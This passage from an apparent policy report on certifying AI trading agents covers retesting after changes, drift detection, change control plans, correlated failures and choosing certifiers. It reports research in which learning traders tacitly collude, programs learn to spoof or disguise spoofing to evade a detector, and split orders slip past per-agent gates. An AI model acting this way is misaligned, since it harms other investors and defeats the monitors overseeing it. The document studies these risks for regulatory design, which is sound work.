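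In the last case, the market changes while the agent stays the same. Suppose the broker's agent displays an order to buy 200 shares at a price where other traders want 300, so its order makes up 40% of the visible demand. If most of the other traders withdraw, leaving orders for only 50 shares, the same order makes up 80%, and cancelling it will affect other traders much more. The objection as stated doesn't apply, because the agent hasn't changed, but the supervisor still has an outdated certificate. The turmoil in India's closing auction, which NSE's chief executive blamed on algorithms, may have been an example.

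### What counts as a material change

Regulators need a rule for which changes require new tests. ESMA requires tests after each "material change", meaning any modification that could affect how an algorithm, trading system or strategy behaves, how risky it is, or whether it complies with the rules. Firms must approve every such change and record it with a timestamp. The last column of this table applies ESMA's examples of material changes to the broker.

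| Type of change | ESMA's examples | At the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | Staff rewrite the agent's instructions |
| Execution | Order types, slicing, routing | The quoting program starts to split orders |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | The agent starts quoting a 41st share |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic, alerts | The gate's limit rises from 200 shares to 300 |
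| External dependencies | New suppliers or data feeds, changes to trading systems or access | The broker switches to another news service |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | The AI company updates its language model |

The list covers most of the six kinds of change, and ESMA says it isn't exhaustive. It doesn't mention an agent's memory. Read literally, the definition would include a new note in that memory, because a note may alter the agent's behaviour, and the broker would then have to test the agent every morning. ESMA deals with market changes separately because they aren't modifications. Firms must retest their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions that could make the controls ineffective, but this duty doesn't cover the agent's decisions.

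Firms also have some discretion over retesting. ESMA says that they must test after a material change, but for the changes on its list it recommends only that firms "consider" retesting, as good practice. The firm therefore decides whether a change is material, and pays for the test if it is.

India's rule is stricter as written. SEBI requires brokers to seek the exchange's approval for any change to an approved algorithm, however small, though it lets the exchanges specify when an algorithm needs approval again. If the logic of a black-box algorithm changes, the supplier must register it as a new algorithm and write a new research report.

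The effect of this rule depends on what counts as "logic" in an agent built on a language model. If the logic includes the agent's memory, the supplier would need a new registration every day. If it includes only the code and instructions, the agent's behaviour could change a great deal without a new registration. The rule also doesn't cover many slow agents. According to Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, customers who write their own algorithms need approval for later changes to the logic only if the algorithm is registered, so they can change an agent below the registration threshold of 10 orders per second without approval.

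### Small updates that add up

ESMA warns in its briefing that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It gives this warning once about testing in general and again about AI.

Suppose the broker retests its agent whenever an update changes its average order size by at least 10%. The certified version's orders average 100 shares, and each monthly update raises the average by 3%. After n updates, the average is 100 × 1.03ⁿ shares.

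| Monthly updates | Average order | Change from previous version | Change from certified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 shares | – | – |
| 1 | 103 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 106 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 109 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 113 | 3% | 12.6% |
| 12 | 143 | 3% | 43% |

If the broker compares each version only with the previous one, it never retests, even though the average order grows by 43% within a year. The gate doesn't catch this growth because it only rejects orders above 200 shares. If the broker instead compares each version with the certified one, the fourth update triggers a retest.

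If that version passes, it becomes the new reference point, and the eighth and twelfth updates trigger retests too. The average order could still reach 143 shares, but a certifier would have tested the agent three times along the way. The pass mark has to stay the same, because if each retest only required the new version to be nearly as safe as the last one, the standard could slip a little each time.

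The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for medical devices. Many manufacturers get a new device authorised by comparing it with an older one. If the older device's manufacturer has since changed it under a plan that the FDA approved in advance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) requires comparing the new device with the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

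The broker also has to track more than one measure, because an agent could keep its average order at 100 shares while doubling the fraction of orders it cancels within a second. The certificate should therefore list several measures, such as order size, time to cancellation, spread and the fraction of orders the gate rejects, with the certified value of each.

### Frozen versions, expiry dates and triggers

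The simplest remedy is to forbid changes. The broker can freeze its agent's files and identify them by a hash, the digital fingerprint used in clause 1 of the specimen certificate. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the string. Anyone can then check whether the certified version is running. At Knight, comparing hashes across the eight servers would have revealed the one with the old code.

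Without such an identifier, outsiders may be unable to tell which version a certificate's evidence covers. *Version-to-Evidence Traceability in Prescription Digital Therapeutics* (Lakhan, 2026) reports an audit of the FDA's public records on 15 families of software that doctors prescribe as treatment. All 15 had clinical evidence, but only one had a public document that named the version in the trial and matched it to the authorised version. Lakhan notes that the FDA may have received version histories it didn't publish, so the finding doesn't show that testing was poor. But a doctor reading the public records usually couldn't tell whether the evidence applied to the version she was prescribing.

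The broker can't calculate a hash for a language model on the AI company's servers. It could instead run an openly available model on its own servers, or negotiate for a fixed version. ESMA wants outsourcing contracts to give firms continuing access to data, test documents and records about the algorithms they use, so a broker would have some support for requesting a fixed version. NSE requires suppliers' strategies to run on the broker's servers, where the broker can check whether a file has changed.

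A frozen agent keeps its faults and can't adapt to a new market. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in European medicine. AI devices that keep learning can adjust to new patients and new clinical practices, which gradually make a static model less accurate. But an update may require a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell static models. A strict rule on changes can therefore lead to software that still matches its certificate but performs worse over time.

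Expiry dates limit how long a certificate stays in force after a change that nobody has noticed. If a silent update is equally likely to come at any time during a three-month certificate, the outdated certificate stays in force for six weeks on average. With a one-month certificate, the average is about two weeks, but the certifier has three times as much work. In either case, the update could come on the second day and leave the certificate outdated for almost its entire term.

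A trigger starts a new test as soon as a measurement crosses a set threshold. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting medical AI, gives the example of a model that identifies high-risk patients. Its owner reviews the model every quarter and validates it again if the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10% or if the model's accuracy score falls below 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The first trigger detects a change in the model's surroundings before anyone knows whether that change has done harm, and the second detects a fall in performance. The broker could also retest if the shares it trades became 50% more volatile than in the test, or if the average order moved 10% from its certified value.

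New tests take time, so the agent also needs a rule to follow until they are finished. The operating envelope would shrink the agent's orders as soon as the market left the tested conditions. *The Agentic Regulator* similarly proposes giving agents less autonomy in riskier environments. An envelope works well for a sudden price move, which software can measure within seconds. It doesn't help with an unannounced model update on a calm day, because every market measurement would still be inside the envelope.

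### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's method is to approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA wants each plan to have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
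- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. The plan should also state how often changes will happen and whether people or software will make them. The FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests setting boundaries for them. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which is illegal.

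A financial supervisor could approve a similar plan along with the broker's certificate.

| Planned change | Boundaries | Test before use | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly recalibration of the quoting program | Spreads from ten cents to one dollar, average order within 10% of the certified value | 250 simulated days that the broker hasn't seen, with the original pass mark | Keep the old settings |
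| Newer language model from the same company | Same instructions, tools and gate | The same 250-day test, then a month on live data without sending orders | Keep the old model, or stop the agent if the company withdraws it |
| Up to ten more shares | Price and trading volume similar to the first 40 | Conformance test and simulated trading in the new shares | Don't add the shares |

Under such a plan, the broker could adopt a better model within weeks, and the supervisor would know beforehand which test the new model had to pass. The broker would need a new certificate if it wanted its agent to start betting on takeover news, since that isn't market making.

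These plans are still fairly rare in medicine. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among the 168 such devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%, with 15 of them in radiology. The share may have grown since, because manufacturers had only draft guidance until the FDA issued the final text that December, which it has since reissued (FDA, 2025). The count doesn't cover how the devices performed after their manufacturers changed them, which a financial supervisor would most want to know.

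*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how an update made under a plan was tested. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data appeared in both the training set and the test set. The manufacturer also checked that the new version was not inferior to the previous one for particular groups of patients.

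The fixed targets prevent overall accuracy from slipping over many updates. The check on patient groups is weaker because it compares each update only with the previous version. If each update could pass while performing up to two percentage points worse for some group, five updates could lower performance for that group by ten points. A trading certificate should use fixed targets for everything, including performance on volatile days, which are easy to overlook in an average.

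Freyer and colleagues welcome change control plans but consider them a partial solution. The plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and changes to innovative AI are often hard to foresee. They write that American experience shows a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They also find that plans can't accommodate open-ended learning or agents that consult databases whose contents change. Philips, one of the organisations behind the article, makes medical devices and would benefit from easier updates, but the limitation follows from how the plans work. The broker's agent reads new stories every day, so it is closer to the systems the plans can't accommodate than to Fibresolve.

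The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance, but that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rule doesn't bind the broker. But anyone writing a change plan for trading agents would also have to decide how much detail to include. "We may improve the model" is too vague to test, and a list of exact new settings would be out of date before the broker needed it.

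A newer problem arises when AI chooses the changes. The broker might generate 50 versions of its instructions and have a second language model pick the best. The winner could be the version that best fits the second model's biases, which isn't necessarily the safest. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses this problem for medical devices. It reports that a 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests benchmarking modified generative AI devices again, but that the FDA paper doesn't specify what evidence an update needs if an AI judge selected it. The article proposes that manufacturers have such updates evaluated independently. The broker's equivalent would be a final test that doesn't involve the second model.

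These plans are also easier to use in medicine than in trading. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had the disease, whereas reviewers may disagree about whether a sequence of orders was spoofing. Other traders may also change their behaviour when the broker's agent changes, while a software update has no effect on a patient's lungs.

### How long drift takes to notice

Drift is a gradual shift in an agent's behaviour, or in its market, away from what the certifier tested. Monitoring can reveal drift that no plan covered, but it is slow to detect rare problems.

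Suppose the broker divides each trading day into 20 sessions of about 20 minutes. After a silent update, its agent starts to breach a conduct rule in 0.5% of sessions, and a detector catches every breach. If the sessions are independent, the formula for clean test sessions applies here too, and the broker needs about 3/0.005 = 600 sessions, or 30 trading days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach.

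| Share of sessions with a breach | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one | Trading days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | 3 |
| 0.5% | about 600 | 30 |
| 0.05% | about 6,000 | 300 |

Thirty trading days is six weeks, about half the life of the specimen certificate. A fault ten times rarer would probably outlast the certificate.

If the detector catches only half of the breaches, the wait doubles to about 60 trading days. Detection is also harder if the agent sometimes breached the rule before it changed. Suppose the certified agent did so in 0.1% of sessions and the rate has now risen to 0.5%. One breach would be weak evidence of a change, so the broker could wait for three within 600 sessions. That would happen only about 2% of the time at the old rate, but only about 58% of the time at the new rate, so the broker would often miss the change even after six weeks.

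Common events reveal drift much faster. An agent that replaces 160 orders a minute sends 1,600 in ten minutes. A gate that normally rejects 1 order in 1,000 would reject one or two of these. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, the gate would reject about 16, and the broker could investigate promptly. ESMA expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls are triggered and to use the counts when reviewing the limits. The same counts could give early warning of a change in the agent. They wouldn't reveal every fault, since an agent could start spoofing with orders small enough to pass the gate.

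Monitors also need a fixed reference point. A monitor that compares this week with last week will miss slow drift, just as the broker missed the 43% growth in its orders when it compared each version with the one before.

Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the fault. At a rate of 0.5%, about three breaches occur in 600 sessions. If each is a self-trade worth a few hundred dollars, the broker can accept finding out in six weeks. But a single runaway order could put the broker out of business, so the gate has to stop it without waiting for a detector.

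### The cost of recertifying often

Frequent recertification keeps the certificate more up to date with the agent that is trading, but it also delays fixes to the agent. The broker Angel One reports that registration in India takes 10 working days for a standard algorithm and 7 for one that only executes orders using disclosed logic. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of similar delays in medicine, where regulatory bottlenecks could keep beneficial improvements from patients without good change control plans.

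Whether to delay a repair for retesting depends on how much harm the existing fault would do in the meantime and how much harm the retest would be expected to prevent. Suppose a fault in the broker's agent does $5,000 of harm a day, and the available repair has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that would do $400,000 of harm. A retest takes ten working days and would catch the new fault 60% of the time. Waiting for the retest costs 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 and prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $400,000 = $12,000 of expected harm, so the broker should install the repair at once and test it afterwards. Waiting would be worthwhile if the original fault did less than $1,200 of harm a day, because ten days of harm would then total less than $12,000.

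The broker could also stop the agent until the retest is finished. That would end the harm, but the broker would earn nothing from market making, and people who wanted to trade those 40 shares would get worse prices.

Computing is a small part of the expense. At *TradeGauntlet*'s average price per reply, the language model's replies for 250 simulated days would cost less than $100. But if a reviewer can check ten simulated days in one working day, reading the results takes five weeks. A certifier that repeated the test every month would need more than one full-time reviewer for this agent alone. It could save money by having reviewers read only the days that software flags as suspicious, but they might then miss problems on the other days.

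More frequent updates also create more chances for a fault to go undetected. With the figures above, 5% of updates introduce a serious fault and the retest misses 40% of those, so 2% of updates introduce a serious fault that goes undetected. Over 12 monthly updates, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. With four quarterly updates it is about 8%, though a quarterly update would probably contain more changes and so carry more risk. A rule that makes each update expensive will lead firms to make fewer of them, which is partly good, but it will also tempt them to describe a material change as a minor one.

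A supervisor could reduce these costs by letting the broker make some changes without waiting for approval. The broker should always be able to stop the agent, drop a share from its list or lower a limit, and report the change afterwards. Software can often prove that a new gate is stricter, meaning that the old gate would have accepted every order the new one accepts. But if the agent holds 900 shares and the broker cuts the limit to 500, the gate must still let the agent sell.

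Going back to the last certified version can be unsafe even when a hash confirms that the broker has restored the right files. When Knight's staff went back to the old code during the crisis, they made the losses worse, because the orders reaching that code had changed. The broker should therefore rehearse the return to an earlier version with current orders, data and venue connections before it needs to do so in a hurry.

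## Why certified agents can still make an unsafe market

A supervisor could hold an accurate, up-to-date certificate for every agent in a market and still find no warning of a crash in any of the certificates. Each certificate describes only one agent, but prices depend on what all the agents do at once.

### Twenty agents that sell at the same moment

Suppose twenty firms each run an agent that limits its losses by selling a share once it falls 5% in a day. Each agent sells 1% of the share's normal daily volume over ten minutes. A certifier tests one of them in a simulated market, where the sale lowers the price by a further 0.1%. The agent stays within its limits and passes, and so do the other nineteen.

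One afternoon the share falls 5% and all twenty agents sell. In ten minutes they sell 20% of a day's volume, when about 2.6% would be normal. If each sale lowers the price by 0.1%, the share falls another 2%. The fall would probably be larger in practice, because buyers tend to withdraw from a falling market. Unlike the Nordic crash of 2022, which began with one firm's mistake, this fall happens without anyone making a mistake.

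How far the selling spreads depends on the distance between the agents' thresholds, which testing a single agent can't measure. Suppose the thresholds are half a percentage point apart, from 5% to 14.5%. The first agent's sale takes the fall from 5% to 5.1%, which doesn't trigger the next agent, so the selling stops. If the thresholds are only 0.05 points apart, the first sale triggers two more, and the selling continues until all twenty agents have sold, even though their test reports would look much the same in both markets.

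A certifier could require each agent to sell less, but the right limit depends on how many agents there are, which someone examining one agent doesn't know. To keep combined selling to 5% of daily volume, each of twenty agents could sell 0.25%, but each of a hundred could sell only 0.05%. A tight limit would also leave each firm holding shares that it has good reason to sell.

### Two traders who learn not to compete

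Agents can also do harm by competing less than they should. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the main evidence, using a simulation of a small market. In each round, two traders know an asset's true value and decide how much of it to buy or sell. A "noise trader" adds random orders. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price, and another group of investors trades on price alone.

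An example with invented numbers shows why the two traders would gain by holding back. The market expects the asset to be worth $100, but both traders know it is worth $112. Every share they buy raises the price by one cent.

| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
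| 450 | 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If each trader looks only at its own profit in the current round, both buy 400 shares. If they act as a cartel, both buy 300 and earn 12.5% more. But each could then earn even more by buying 450 while the other buys 300.

Dou and colleagues gave both traders to programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

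new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs mostly choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose whichever order has the highest estimate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market and ended a session only when neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they still earned more than competing traders would have, in two different ways.

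When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish each other for placing larger orders. In the example, both programs buy 300 shares. If A buys 450 instead, the price reaches $107.50 rather than $106, and both programs place large orders in the next round. A gains $225 from its larger order, but two rounds of full competition would cost it $400. In the simulations, the programs ignored very small price deviations and punished larger ones for about two rounds. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the gain a perfect cartel would have made. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers hid the last price from the programs.

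When there was a lot of random trading, the programs colluded through a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose A tries buying 450 shares while B buys 300, and the noise trader happens to buy 800. The price rises to $115.50 and A loses $1,575. A then lowers its profit estimate for large orders and rarely tries one again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise trader had sold 800 shares instead, A would have made $5,625 and repeated the order until its estimate fell back to the true average of $2,025. Bad luck therefore distorts the estimates for longer than good luck does. Both programs end up avoiding large orders, and each profits because the other does too.

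Either way, the market suffered. It became harder to trade without moving the price, and prices reflected less of what the traders knew.

### How far the result carries

Other investors lose the same money whether or not this behaviour is called collusion, so a supervisor responsible for market quality has reason to care about it. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word because collusion requires an agreement and the agents made none. Antitrust enforcement mostly doesn't cover the behaviour either, because it looks for communication or shared intent, as Dou and colleagues point out.

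Slow learning is a more serious problem for the result. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one decision a minute, the rate of the hypothetical broker's agent, 20 million rounds would take about 205 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. That answers part of the objection, but it is less clear that programs trained separately at two firms would collude once they traded in the same market.

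Newer algorithms learn much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that two programs setting product prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at one decision a minute. In 36% of his simulations, they had also learned punishments that made undercutting for one round unprofitable. But his market has no random demand, which makes learning easier than on a stock exchange.

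The outcome also depends on how the programs learn. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studied "bandit" algorithms, which learn from their own rewards without tracking the state of the market. Two identical algorithms always colluded if they chose their actions deterministically, but never did in the long run if they belonged to a broad class that keeps some randomness in its choices. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) likewise found that a form of collusion between simple learners disappeared when the learners were designed to explore carefully or to estimate what other actions would have earned. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, exploration gradually fell to zero.

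A certificate could therefore require a learning program to keep exploring. This would cost the firm money, since some of its live orders would be experiments. The results for bandit algorithms also may not carry over to programs that remember past prices. Dou and colleagues warn against limiting a program's memory or complexity, which might prevent punishment but could make the learning error worse.

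Their own market is small and artificial, and they call it a proof of concept. In the version with little random trading, the programs captured less of the possible gain as the number of traders rose from four to nine. The result is best read as a warning about markets with few competitors, which could include the market for some of the broker's 40 medium-sized companies.

### What a certifier of one trader would have seen

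If a certifier had examined only trader A after its training, it would have found no messages to B and no instruction to cooperate. A's orders were 25% smaller than competition would have produced, so they would have passed any limit on size, and the certifier might even have credited A with being cautious. Reading the table of 46,500 estimates would not have helped much. *The Illusion of Collusion* cites research suggesting that even an audit of an agent's data and learning algorithm may not reveal whether the agent has learned to charge too much.

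A certifier might learn more by provoking the agent. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) tested a pricing program by forcing its rival to raise or cut prices. The program cut its price after the rival cut and generally raised it after the rival raised. A certifier could run a similar test in a simulated market by making B buy 450 shares and watching what A does next.

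This would detect punishment but not the learning error, because a trader that is merely timid doesn't react. To detect timidity, the certifier would have to make A place larger orders and see whether its average profit rose, as it does from $1,800 to $2,025 in the example. Even then, A might have a good reason to hold back. With the noise trader buying or selling 800 shares, the larger order could lose up to $1,575 or gain up to $5,625, while the smaller order could lose only up to $600 or gain up to $4,200. It would be odd for a safety test to ask a firm why its agent wasn't more aggressive.

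The certifier also needs a realistic agent B, because agent A learned its behaviour against one particular rival. That rival normally belongs to another firm, which has no reason to lend it out.

### Whether certification makes agents more alike

Certification could make these problems worse. Testing is expensive, so firms might choose a model and design that have already passed, and more agents would then share the same faults.

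Suppose each of twenty agents misreads a headline and sells heavily on 2% of trading days. If their errors are independent, five or more will make the mistake on the same day about once a century. Now suppose all twenty firms switch to the same certified model, which makes the mistake on only 1% of days. Each agent errs half as often as before, but they all err together, so all twenty sell heavily on the same day two or three times a year.

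The standard could also synchronise agents that have nothing else in common. If twenty market makers hold the specimen certificate and each offers to buy 200 shares, clause 4 cuts their combined offers from 4,000 shares to 2,000 as soon as the price moves more than 5% in ten minutes. A certifier could avoid this by giving each agent its own threshold, drawn at random from a range such as 3% to 8%.

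Nobody has yet certified enough trading agents to show whether firms would converge, so the evidence is indirect. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say that similar algorithms help collusion but aren't necessary for it. They compare a shared foundation model to the hub of a cartel whose members never speak to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that market rules that cope with random errors may not cope when traders all make the same errors. The best evidence from live trading is still the buying rush in Barton and colleagues' fleet, where every account used the same language model.

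Other evidence is more reassuring. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded in a type of experiment in which groups of people often produce large price bubbles. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's fundamental value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. But their strategies varied less than people's did.

Those findings are consistent if there are two kinds of herding. One is buying because others are buying, which inflates bubbles, and the models seem to do this less than people do. The other is reacting the same way to the same news without looking at anyone else, and less varied strategies would make that more likely. A certifier could easily miss the second kind, since each agent's reaction may look reasonable on its own.

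Agents that share a model can still behave differently. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language-model agents different strategies in a simulated stock market and found that they stuck to them. Whether the market produced bubbles or reacted too little to news depended on the mix of agents. Firms also have a reason to choose different strategies, since a strategy that everyone uses earns less. Certification is least likely to reduce this variety if the standard specifies what an agent must not do and leaves the design to the firm.

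### Testing agents together

The natural response is to test many agents in one simulated market, as Hall's call for sandbox tests implies. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put portfolio managers built on language models into a simulated market, compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. BIS also plans to study how the agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour.

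The project appears to have published no results yet. It is about how managers divide money among investments, so it will be more relevant to simultaneous selling than to market makers who quote prices every second. The Bank of England told members of Parliament in April that its testing would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

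A firm can run a simpler version on its own by filling a simulated market with copies of its agent. One copy of the selling agent lowers the price by 0.1% and twenty lower it by 2%, so the certificate could state both figures. At *TradeGauntlet*'s average price per reply, a 250-day test with twenty copies would cost about $1,800. The 2% figure would give the supervisor a rough idea of what happens if the design becomes popular, though real rivals aren't exact copies and simulated prices respond imperfectly to large sales.

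Testing against rivals' real agents is much harder. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. If each firm updates its agent once a month, one of them changes almost every trading day. The broker's certificate could therefore go out of date because of a change at another firm that the broker could not detect. The firms would also have to hand working copies to somebody they trust with their strategies, probably the supervisor.

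*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, recommends stress-testing models for "synchronicity". The AFM sees the testing that RTS 6 already requires as a basis for this. It also wants supervisors to examine how models interact, as well as individual strategies, and identifies three sources of trouble: a few firms dominating trading, firms using similar models, and models relying on the same outside information.

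In the AFM's example of shared information, an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely posted in April 2025 that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, before the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models but doesn't separate their trades from those of people, who can also fall for a false post. Even so, a useful test would be to plant one false headline in the news feed of all twenty copies and count how many act on it.

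### Manipulation spread across several agents

Interactions can also hide manipulation. In the spoofing example, a market maker placed a decoy order for 5,000 shares, which the broker's gate would block. But 25 agents could split the same decoy into orders of 200 shares each, the maximum in the specimen certificate, and cancel them together after one of the agents had sold. Each gate would check only one small, ordinary order.

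*The Agentic Regulator* uses spoofing to illustrate its layers of oversight. It draws on earlier experiments in which trading programs learned to spoof in simulated markets. One program, whose only goal was profit, spoofed much less often after researchers discouraged sequences of orders that resembled known spoofing. Another learned to disguise its spoofing as honest market making. When researchers trained it against a detector, it eventually had to become an honest market maker to escape detection.

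*The Agentic Regulator* would place controls like these beside each model. A detector for the whole firm would combine the orders of all its agents, so it could add up the 25 small orders if they came from one broker. If they came from 25 brokers, only the layer run by the regulator could connect them, and it would alert a human investigator. The case study is a design whose parts other researchers tested separately. Nobody has yet shown that the layers work together, or how many false alarms they would raise when honest market makers all cancel their orders in response to the same bad news.

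The regulator's layer could also send new limits that every firm's controls must enforce. This would help in an emergency, but a bad limit would reach every firm at once. *The Agentic Regulator* recommends independently designed controls so that a single fault doesn't disable all of them, and the same reasoning applies to the agents.

### A kill switch for the whole market

In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She suggested exploring whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the idea of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. She didn't propose a design for either.

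One difficulty with the switch is deciding whom to stop. Suppose a share is falling, and agents want to sell 10,000 shares and buy 14,000, while everyone else wants to sell 20,000 and buy 6,000. Sell orders exceed buy orders by 10,000 shares. If the supervisor switches off only the agents, the gap grows to 14,000, because the agents were buying more than they were selling. Stopping everyone avoids this but leaves nobody able to trade. Agents might also learn which price triggers the switch and sell just before the share reaches it.

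A supervisor would need to know within seconds which orders come from agents and whether those orders are to buy or sell. Order identifiers like India's could supply some of that information.

### What a certificate could require

| Measure | What one firm's certificate could require | What needs a view of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with many agents | A test with many copies of the firm's own agent | Tests against rivals' agents |
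| Spread-out thresholds | A threshold drawn at random | Checking that the thresholds really are spread out |
| Tests for learned collusion | Provoking the agent with a simulated rival | Comparing spreads and profits across firms |
| Detection of shared spoofing | A detector that combines all the firm's agents | Connecting orders from different firms |
| Counting similar agents | The language model's name and version, and a tag on every order | Working out how much trading depends on each model |
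| Market-wide kill switch | Proof that the agent obeys a halt within one second | Deciding when to halt, and whom |

The certificates would help the supervisor even with the tasks in the last column, by showing which agents use which model. Suppose twenty market makers in the same shares run on one model, and a twenty-first firm applies with an equally safe agent on that model. If the standard covers only the agent, the supervisor has no ground for refusing, although each approval makes the market more fragile. It would need a separate power, such as one to cap how much of the trading in a share can depend on one model. The AFM has asked whether supervisors should have more ways to act when interactions between models disrupt a market, but has not said what those should be.

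## Who should issue the certificate and who answers when it is wrong

The specimen certificate for the broker's agent came from "a named certifier". This certifier could be the broker itself, a venue, a private auditor or the supervisor. These candidates differ in what they know, how independent they are, how much work they can take on and whether they can see the broker's secrets.

### Four possible certifiers

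| Certifier | Knowledge of the agent | Independence from the broker | Capacity | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broker | The most, except about the language model | None | Enough for its own agent, if it has skilled staff | Full |
| A venue | Every order the agent sends to that venue | Partial, since it earns fees from the agent's trades | Enough for technical tests | Little beyond the orders |
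| A private auditor | Whatever it tests or the broker shows it | Weak if the broker chooses and pays it | Could grow with demand | By contract |
| The supervisor | Orders from all venues, and any records it demands | Strong | Small | By law, though firms resist |

The broker's own word is good enough for claims that outsiders can easily disprove. If it certifies that no order above 200 shares leaves the firm, the venue's records will show any order that breaks the limit. Its word is not enough for a claim that staff review the detector's alerts, because no outsider would notice if they stopped.

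A venue is well placed to test the kill switch because it receives the cancellations and can time them. It is a less convincing judge of the agent's conduct, because a market maker brings it business and a strict venue could lose the broker to a competitor. The broker's agent also trades on two venues, and each venue sees only part of its trading.

The supervisor is the most independent but has few staff. If reviewing a 250-day test takes one reviewer five weeks, ten reviewers could handle about 90 tests a year, enough for about 22 agents whose certificates expire every three months. Firms might also resist handing over their secrets, as they did in the American dispute over source code. A supervisor that had certified an agent might also be slow to admit that the agent was unsafe.

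Private auditors could take on more of the work, but an auditor that depends on the broker for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on whether a supervisor can fix this comes from factories in India.

### The trial in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Among the plants that researchers later studied, each chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. To limit the conflict of interest, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

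These safeguards didn't work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors presumably skipped measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to try another system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

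- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" came without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

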